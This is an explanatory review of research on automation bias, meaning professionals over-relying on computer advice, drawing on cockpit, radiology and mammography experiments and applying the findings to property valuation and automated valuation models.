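# Automation bias in professional use of AI advice: evidence from aviation, medicine and finance, and how it appears in surveying and valuation

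## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to use a computer's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other evidence. For example, a mortgage lender asks a valuer to value a semi-detached house and includes a software estimate of £460,000, which the valuer reads before seeing the house. The valuer measures the rooms and notes a dated kitchen. Two similar houses on the same road sold a few months ago for about £400,000, but the valuer decides those prices look a little low, finds a more expensive sale half a mile away, and reports a value of £450,000. The valuer would sincerely attribute that figure to the inspection and the sales, but without the software estimate it might well have been £400,000.

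Valuers estimate what a property would sell or let for, and lenders, buyers and courts act on their estimates. Their main evidence is other properties that have recently been sold or let, called comparables. Surveying is the wider profession, which also includes inspecting buildings for defects, measuring land and floor space, and advising on construction costs. Many valuers and other surveyors belong to the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which sets professional rules for its members worldwide. Two sorts of software matter most for this work. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a property's value from data on the property and on past sales. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle text. Surveyors can use them to turn site notes into report paragraphs, summarise leases and search long documents for a clause or a date.

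### Commission and omission errors

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, credit it to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran flight-task experiments with NASA in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier's group: the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental short cut. Under this definition, agreeing with a computer, even when it is wrong, is automation bias only if the person relied on its output instead of carefully seeking and assessing the information.

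Skitka sorted the resulting errors into two kinds in *Automation*, the final report on the NASA work. A commission error means acting on wrong computer advice although other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a valuer measures a property at 96 square metres but adopts the valuation of an AVM that used a recorded area of 120, which still included a demolished annexe. An omission error means missing a problem because the computer did not flag it. For example, defect-spotting software marks two cracked tiles in drone photographs of a roof but misses split leadwork at the chimney that is plainly visible in one photograph, and the surveyor reports only the tiles.

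A person can make a commission error by never looking at the other evidence, or by seeing that it conflicts with the computer and siding with the computer anyway. Skitka designed several experiments to tell these two causes apart. For example, one valuer might never compare the two floor areas, while another might notice the gap and assume that the database is more reliable. A rule that valuers must measure every house would not help the second valuer.

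### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Suppose one in twenty of the AVM figures a lender's valuer audits is badly wrong, but the valuer opens only one file in two hundred. This valuer checks too rarely, whereas automation bias concerns how a person uses the output in a particular decision. Complacency often leads to automation bias, usually as an omission error. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

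Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to pull their later estimate towards it. The number need not come from a computer, and a seller's asking price can have the same effect. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias, and in the opening case the two are hard to separate. But either can occur without the other. A valuer can carefully weigh every comparable and still value a property £15,000 too high because of a number on the instruction sheet. The surveyor who missed the leadwork showed automation bias without anchoring, since there was no number to anchor on.

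Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means discounting computer advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, an AVM may do very well on a flat in a large block of near-identical flats, thirty of which sold last year. A valuer who ignores it there because they once saw it misprice a thatched cottage gives up accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, class this as under-reliance and list distrust after past errors among its possible causes.

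### Reliance and over-reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as behaviour because people can rely on a tool they don't trust. A valuer who distrusts an AVM may still copy its figure when short of time, so a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether over-reliance has occurred.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They exclude cases where the two agree because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

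Guo and colleagues use a rational benchmark because the usual scoring can give contradictory results. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers list the mistakes, most are wrong AI recommendations that people accepted, which looks like following it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating the performance lost by following the AI at the wrong rate from the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions. If an AVM beats a valuer on 60 houses out of 100, and the valuer goes with the AVM on exactly 60, the rate is perfect. But if the valuer's own figure was better on 25 of those 60, the valuer still has a serious problem judging when to follow the AVM.

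### Three measures

The most direct measure counts how often people change their judgement after seeing advice. It requires a first judgement, made before any advice, and a correct answer to compare it with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) classifies responses into four outcomes, all from cases in which either the person's first judgement or the software's advice was correct, but not both.

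| First judgement | Software | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Sound judgement kept |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correction missed |

A negative consultation is a case in which a correct first judgement changes to a wrong one after wrong advice. The rate is:

negative consultation rate = negative consultations / all judgements made with advice

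Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 negative consultations among 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, against 29 helpful corrections. The 560 include cases where a negative consultation was impossible because the software was right or the person was wrong to begin with. Suppose an AVM is wrong on 100 houses out of 1,000, a valuer's first figure is right on 80 of those 100, and the valuer changes 20 of those 80 figures to wrong ones. The rate is 2% of all judgements but 25% of those where the error was possible. If the AVM improved, the 2% would fall even if the valuer's habits stayed the same.

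Some of the 38 may also be ordinary inconsistency. The pathologists judged each image once alone and once with AI, two weeks apart, and no group judged the images twice without AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. A pathologist who estimated 27% the first time and 23% two weeks later would cross that threshold without any influence from the AI.

Property values have no such line, and researchers must choose a tolerance, say 10% either side of the eventual sale price. That makes the count blunt, and the second measure, the weight of advice, is finer. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

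weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a valuer first values a house at £400,000, then sees a software estimate of £460,000 and settles on £430,000, the weight is (430 − 400) / (460 − 400) = 30 / 60 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the valuer ignored the software, and 1 means the valuer adopted its figure. If the house then sells for £400,000, the final figure counts as right under a 10% tolerance and no negative consultation is recorded, although the software estimate raised the valuation by £30,000.

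The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. For example, a first figure of £400,000, advice of £402,000 and a final figure of £406,000 give a weight of 3. A valuer who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers commonly reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that resetting negative weights to 0 biases the average towards finding that people take advice.

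Neither measure fits the valuer in the opening case, who saw £460,000 before forming any view and so has no first estimate to compare. The anchoring index gets round this by comparing groups. Researchers give two groups the same property and different numbers, and then calculate:

anchoring index = (average estimate, high-anchor group − average estimate, low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

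If one group sees £460,000 and averages £435,000, and the other sees £360,000 and averages £395,000, the index is £40,000 / £100,000 = 0.4. The measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first had a separate group estimate the quantities without an anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that the numbers were high and low but still believable. They compared medians, and their mean index was 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, found a higher index of 0.61, probably because its anchors were hints that contained some real information about the answer. An AVM figure also contains real information, so part of any index measured with one will reflect sensible use of evidence.

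All three measures require a definite piece of advice, which language models rarely give. For example, a surveyor might write a paragraph on damp over six exchanges with a chatbot. The paragraph might locate the damp correctly but get its cause wrong, and there would be no record of what the surveyor thought beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much users edit the text, whether they open the sources, and how they respond to errors that researchers have planted.

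### Why a high weight is not in itself an error

Good advice deserves weight. If the valuer's errors and the software's are independent, and neither runs systematically high or low, the most accurate blend of the two figures uses this weight:

best weight on the software = valuer's error variance / (valuer's error variance + software's error variance)

Error variance here is the average squared error. When the valuer and the software are equally accurate, the best weight on the software's figure is 0.5. If the valuer is typically out by 10% and the software by 5%, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. On an unusual house where those errors are reversed, it is 0.2. Independence is doubtful in valuation, because an AVM and a valuer often draw on the same past sales. One misleading sale then pushes both figures the same way, and blending them cancels less of the error.

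In experiments, people mostly fall short of these weights. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, rising to 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested good advice. When participants had no useful information about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. A property's value surely belongs nearer the second kind. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) worked out the best possible use of each piece of advice for 89 people judging the direction of moving dots. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight, and they lost most with the better advisers.

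So a weight of 0.5 on a software estimate could be too high, about right or too low. A test for bias needs cases in which the advice is wrong and the person had the means to know it. The demolished annexe is such a case, because the valuer had measured the house. An AVM estimate can also be wrong because the parties to a past sale inflated its price with a secret side payment, but a valuer who follows that estimate is unlucky rather than biased, having had no means of knowing about the payment.

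### Which groups to compare

Suppose three groups of valuers receive the same file. The first group gets no software valuation, the second gets a sound one, and the third gets one that is £60,000 too high. The file contains evidence that the third group's figure is wrong.

Comparing the third group with the first isolates the harm that wrong advice does. Without the first group, researchers can't tell how many valuers would have gone wrong unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten scored any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake before receiving it. As Skitka noted, an unaided group can't make commission errors because it has no advice to follow, so only omission errors can be compared directly with that group. Valuation studies can partly get around this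 by counting how often unaided valuers land near the inflated figure by themselves.

Comparing the second group with the first shows the benefit of sound advice, which can be large. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, although wrong alerts led participants into commission errors and missing alerts led them into omission errors. Comparing the second group with the third tests whether valuers can tell good figures from bad. If both groups move equally far towards the figure they see, the valuers cannot tell the difference. These comparisons do not show whether it matters that the figure came from a computer, because people also follow colleagues. Testing that would require a further group that sees the same wrong figure with a colleague's name on it.

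Most experiments differ from working life in two ways. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and 20 asked participants for a first judgement before showing them the advice. Researchers need that first judgement to measure the effect of the advice, but giving it may make participants think harder than a valuer who opens an instruction and sees a suggested value of £460,000 before forming a view.

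Whether the software helps or harms in practice also depends on how often it is wrong, and experimenters usually set that rate to suit the experiment. Suppose sound figures from an AVM reduce a valuer's average error by £8,000 and wrong ones increase it by £20,000. If the AVM is wrong one time in ten, the valuer's average error falls by £5,200 per house. If it is wrong three times in ten, the average error of the same valuer with the same habits rises by £400.

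## What did the cockpit studies find?

By the 1990s, cockpit computers could calculate routes, detect faults and recommend responses. In an experiment described in Skitka's report for NASA, such an aid raised people's overall scores but led them to miss events that people without it almost always caught.

### The flight-task experiment

Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marker on the map, another when a gauge entered its red zone, and a reset button when three gauges went red together. The flights contained 100 such events. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away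 for too long missed the event.

Half the students also had a monitoring aid, a message panel that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed, a student who looked at both knew to trust the gauge. Valuers seldom have such a reliable check, because comparables can also be misleading.

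Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. But students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, averaging 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it.

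| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives no separate score for the unaided students on the last six events, but subtracting the other two rows from their total leaves about 6. The aided students therefore scored about 11.2 events higher than the unaided ones where the aid was right, 2.3 lower where it was silent and 3.9 lower where it was wrong, a net gain of 5.0. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), they wrote in the abstract that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the total.

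The same figures give a rough break-even point. Each correct message gained a student 0.13 of an event on average (11.2 / 88), and each failure lost 0.52 (6.2 / 12), so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct messages. If the students had kept the same habits, they would have done better without the aid if it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for button presses in a laboratory, but in a cockpit missing an engine fire is far more serious than missing a radio call.

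The scoring also makes the rows hard to compare exactly. Any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing one of the six unannounced events, while only the correct press counted for the other 88. Unaided students noticed 97% of the six but got only 82% of the 88 right, so some of the aid's benefit may have come from indicating which button to press rather than from drawing attention to the event.

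The students who made these errors on average underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated how often its instructions were right by about as much. Students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. The students made no visible use of the attention they saved, as their tracking with the joystick was not significantly better than that of the unaided students and they found the session just as difficult.

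### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Skitka ran three further studies to find out whether people who make commission errors overlook the contrary evidence or discount it. Students saw both readings, so any who still sided with the computer must have been discounting the other evidence.

In a study by Skitka, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down. Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges between 50% and 90%, as well as the distance to the nearest airport. She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average score was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source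 was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equal. The most common individual scores were −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

A study of 69 students given a story about a car's oil warning and one of 61 students given a story about an overheating nuclear reactor found averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Students showed a different bias in these studies. In both stories, one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students tended to follow whichever source indicated action. In the reactor story, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one was needed. In the flight task, the aid told students to act, so some of the wrong instructions they followed may reflect a readiness to act rather than deference to a computer.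 In valuation, this readiness would probably make people less likely to follow the software, because accepting its figure usually takes no action.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence. The scenario studies support this only indirectly. They show that people do not discount contrary evidence when someone shows it to them, states how reliable it is, and gives them nothing else to do. People who glimpse a gauge while steering with a joystick might treat what it shows differently.

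Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the question more directly. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. To check the diagnosis, the students had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged these clicks, so the researchers could see which evidence each student had opened.

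In their first experiment, 18 participants followed the aid the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one. Participants who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no extra time on them.

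The 11 could still have seen the conflict and dismissed it quickly. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Of 88 participants, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. The other participant knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

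Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a standard level. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Eleven people are too few to show how common each cause is, but the result complicates Skitka's conclusion. Inattention explains nearly all the errors, as she thought, but some of the inattentive people had looked at the readings. If the same happens in valuation, a file showing that the valuer opened all six comparables is weak evidence that the valuer took in their prices.

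### Monitoring over a longer session

In the flight task, the aid's failures were scattered over about an hour of flying. Other researchers studied how monitoring changes over time and which conditions make it worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly four 30-minute simulation sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

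Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, against 82% for those whose routine's reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People seem to decide how much watching a steady system needs and then watch it less than that, while those using a changing system never settle on an amount.

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel management tasks, leaving participants only the monitoring, and they detected nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the failures were too hard to see. People missed them when they had other work to do and a machine appeared to be handling the monitoring. This matters for valuers, who rarely audit an AVM as their only task and instead look at its figure between inspections and deadlines.

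Participants in these sessions met many failures, but software in professional use may fail much less often. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore gave each participant just one failure in a 30-minute session. More people detected the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both among those monitoring a complex system alongside other tasks and among those doing a simple monitoring task. People who monitored only the complex system performed equally well early and late. The decline on the simple task suggests that competing work is not the only cause. Attention may also drift when monitoring is dull.

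### The attention account

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and most automation bias both come from how people allocate attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling. They may then fail to check a gauge, or look at a reading without taking it in.

Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit of checking an aid less could grow. Each time the aid is right, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less rarely has bad consequences, so the habit strengthens. A failure has the opposite effect, and a larger one than a success does.

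Their second experiment gives this account partial support. Some participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Their trust dropped sharply and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Throughout the session, however, they checked almost everything they needed to, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for participants who had seen no failure. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 participants who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

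The gradual build-up is harder to find in the data. If correct answers make people careless, they should make more errors after a long run of them than after a short one. Among participants with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. Those numbers are too small to show a real fall, but there is no sign of a rise. An afternoon in a laboratory may be too short for the effect to appear. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work such effects develop over months and years, so it remains unclear how a valuer would behave after two years with an AVM that has never been badly wrong.

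### Is complacency only a label?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that "complacency" names a failure without explaining it. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. This reasoning is circular, but it sounds like a finding about the pilot's character.

The word "complacency" sometimes adds only a hint of blame to the description of an error. A survey of pilots at a US airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), uses the heading "distraction complacency" for cases such as a late change of runway, after which the pilots reprogram the flight computer and fail to notice that the aircraft has switched to a different descent mode. "They were busy and did not notice" describes that case just as well.

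Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, had made the point more precisely in 2000. A person watching many instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who checks each one as often as they should will sometimes miss a brief failure. A missed failure therefore does not show carelessness. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the person looked with how often they should have. By this standard, a valuer is complacent only if they audit too few AVM figures, whether or not they miss a bad one.

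The best reply is to measure whether people checked separately from whether they made an error, as the life-support experiments did. Each fault had a fixed set of readings that a person needed to open to verify the diagnosis. Six of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment had not opened all of them, and the researchers could tell this from the log without inferring it from the error. Over the first experiment, participants opened fewer and fewer of the useful but inessential readings, but kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. Without this standard, the fall in clicks would have looked like growing neglect, but Manzey and colleagues regard it as participants learning to check efficiently.

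Moray and Inagaki's argument applies more strongly to the 1993 experiments, because they mainly measured how many failures people detected, not where people looked. Still, a label alone would not let us predict that detection falls when reliability is steady and recovers when the other tasks are removed. Complacency in this sense is a pattern that appears under known conditions and doesn't imply anything about a person's character.

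### Professional pilots

Nearly all of these participants were students or other volunteers who had only recently learned the task. Pilots have years of training, and a mistake in the air could kill them. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. On simulated flights that allowed for both omission and commission errors, the pilots made both kinds despite their professional experience. In another of Skitka's student experiments, having a second crew member, as airline pilots do, made no difference to the number of errors.

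Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were liable to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. The students who remembered a standard nitrogen flow made a similar error. Such false memories could make written reasons less reliable in any profession that depends on them. A valuer who has absorbed a software estimate of £460,000 may later honestly recall that the comparables supported it. The file note would then record a check that the valuer believes took place. A reviewer would have to go back to the sales themselves to find out whether the comparables supported the figure.

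Mosier and colleagues also tried making some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier NASA paper (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), reports the same association among students and commercial pilots.

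The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking more among the 1998 pilots only by looking back through the results, so it is weak evidence that employers should make people feel accountable. Careful pilots may simply check more and also feel more responsible. Imposed accountability could have had no detectable effect because airline pilots already risk their licences on every flight, so an experimenter's instructions may have added very little. Chartered surveyors are in a similar position when they sign a valuation.

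A study of icing by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, comes closer to measuring how wrong advice affects pilots. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, and a pilot who confuses them can make matters worse. Pilots in the study had either no aid, an aid that identified where the ice was, or an aid that also recommended what to do. When the information was accurate, both aids considerably increased the number of correct responses. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger for the aid that recommended an action. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's handling that something did not fit, but they often followed the recommendation anyway.

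The experiment also suggests that the form of the advice matters. An aid that reports ice on the tail leaves the pilot to work out the response, and the pilot may notice a mismatch while doing so. In valuation, the nearest equivalent would be the difference between software that lists recent nearby sales and software that states a value.

### What accidents can prove

In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot flying had unintentionally deactivated the automatic control of airspeed. The aircraft slowed far below its target speed while the crew's displays showed the speed falling. The NTSB concluded that the crew had monitored airspeed poorly because of expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

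Investigators can establish much of this beyond serious doubt from a flight recorder, including the speed at each second and the automation mode, but they cannot tell from it how the same tired crew would have flown the approach without automatic speed control. The NTSB named four influences on the crew's monitoring, and nobody can rerun the flight with one of them removed. In the laboratory, Parasuraman and colleagues could remove the competing tasks, and detection recovered.

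The evidence from accidents is also mixed on whether crews should follow a computer. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe two emergencies from the official reports. In November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The aircraft's alerting computer produced a long series of warnings, each with actions for the crew. It often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly out of balance. Eventually the crew stopped working through the computer's list, concentrated on finding out what still worked, and landed safely.

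American Airlines flight 1400 had an engine fire after take-off from St Louis in September 2007. A warning light had come on shortly before, and the pilots did not consult the checklist for it. Once the fire alarm sounded, they interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks and were late in shutting off fuel to the burning engine. The NTSB attributed later failures partly to this delay. Not finishing a checklist made things worse here, whereas the Qantas crew did well by abandoning a prescribed list of actions. Neither case alone is therefore enough to decide whether pilots should question the computer or follow procedure.

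Neither case shows how often crews follow automated advice too closely, because investigators start from flights on which something went wrong. Many other crews have presumably paid too little attention to their airspeed while the automation was holding it correctly, and nobody wrote a report about them. Nor is there a report on every accident that automation prevented. Negligence claims give a similarly selective picture of valuers. A lender usually sues after a borrower has defaulted and the property has sold for less than the loan, so an equally wrong valuation usually goes unnoticed if the borrower keeps up the payments.

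## What happens when image-reading AI misleads doctors?

Researchers can show doctors the same scan with and without software, whereas a flight can't be rerun without the automation. They can also choose scans that the software gets wrong and compare the doctors' judgements with a known answer. The doctors in these studies are doing a task from their own profession, unlike the students in most of the flight experiments.

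### Wrong categories in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that an AI system had apparently suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

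| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists in the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. Even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

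The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the 80% is their accuracy with correct advice, not without advice. If they would have scored 60% without advice, correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones subtracted 40; if they would have scored 40%, correct suggestions added 40 and wrong ones subtracted 20. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because choosing a neighbouring category counted as wrong too.

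No real AI system produced the suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate does not directly inflate the last column, which covers only the cases with wrong advice. It may have made the radiologists more careful, as an early failure did for the engineering students in the life-support experiments. But the experimenters also decided what the wrong suggestions would be, and a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The experiment shows that radiologists of all levels can be badly misled, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

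Sánchez describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a doctor's mistake after wrong AI advice doesn't show that the computer was to blame. A valuer might be misled just as easily by a wrong figure from a senior colleague.

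### False alarms in brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied how radiologists responded to real mistakes made by a commercial detection program. Nine radiologists searched 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with the program. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, most often a loop in a blood vessel. Kim and colleagues could therefore compare how the same radiologist rated the same spot with and without the false mark, which the mammogram experiment did not allow.

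Three of the nine were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. They rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 judgements without the program, but in only 7 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. Among three qualified radiologists, certainly normal ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. Three specialists in brain imaging gave 19 both times.

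The trainees also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. All three groups read faster with the program, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

The specialists' steadiness seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers. With three people and 30 judgements, Kim and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. The form of the advice may also matter. A mark on a scan points to a particular spot, and a specialist who looks there can recognise a loop. A suggested BI-RADS category sums up the whole image, so it gives the reader no particular spot to check. An AVM figure is more like a BI-RADS category than a mark on a scan.

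False alarms are very common when a program searches for something rare, so the false marks on half the scans in this study are less artificial than the error rate in the mammogram experiment. Kim and colleagues give typical figures: 2% of people have an aneurysm, and programs of this kind flag 91.2% of those who do and 16.5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, that makes about 18 correct flags and 162 false ones, so about one flagged person in ten has an aneurysm. A radiologist in ordinary practice would have to dismiss a larger share of flags than the participants did.

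Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Anyone counting decisions would record the follow-up as over-reliance, although the program had not changed the radiologist's opinion. A valuer could likewise report a figure close to the lender's AVM because a larger gap would mean answering questions about it.

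### Cancers that the software missed

Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the program had missed an aneurysm. Many of the readers in their study assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very little, and were not very worried that it would miss an aneurysm.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when breast-screening software misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program failed to mark.

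The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers without the program and 39% with it, a fall from about ten cancers to five or six, in images the same readers had already read once. These are omission errors, like those of the students who missed events when the monitoring aid gave no alert. The program gave no wrong advice about these images, but the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there.

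The set also included 14 mammograms without cancer that the program had wrongly marked. Surprisingly, readers did better on these with the program, correctly passing 39% of them, compared with 21% when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which the program had marked three areas. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read it alone, but only two did with the program. Each of the program's marks came with a score out of 100, and these three scored only 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the readers.

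The order of the rounds could also explain both results. Everyone read alone first and with the program second, and in the second round readers called fewer of these images suspicious, whether or not they contained cancer. They may have become more reluctant to call any image suspicious by then. A group that read the set twice without the program would show whether this happened. Sánchez notes, however, that readers' eye movements changed only when the program was wrong, which counts against this explanation.

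The change in eye movements was small. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with the program and 0.47 times without it, or about 13 times in half a minute instead of 14. One fewer glance seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked in different places, or looked at the tumour but given it less thought, like the students who opened the nitrogen reading and misremembered it.

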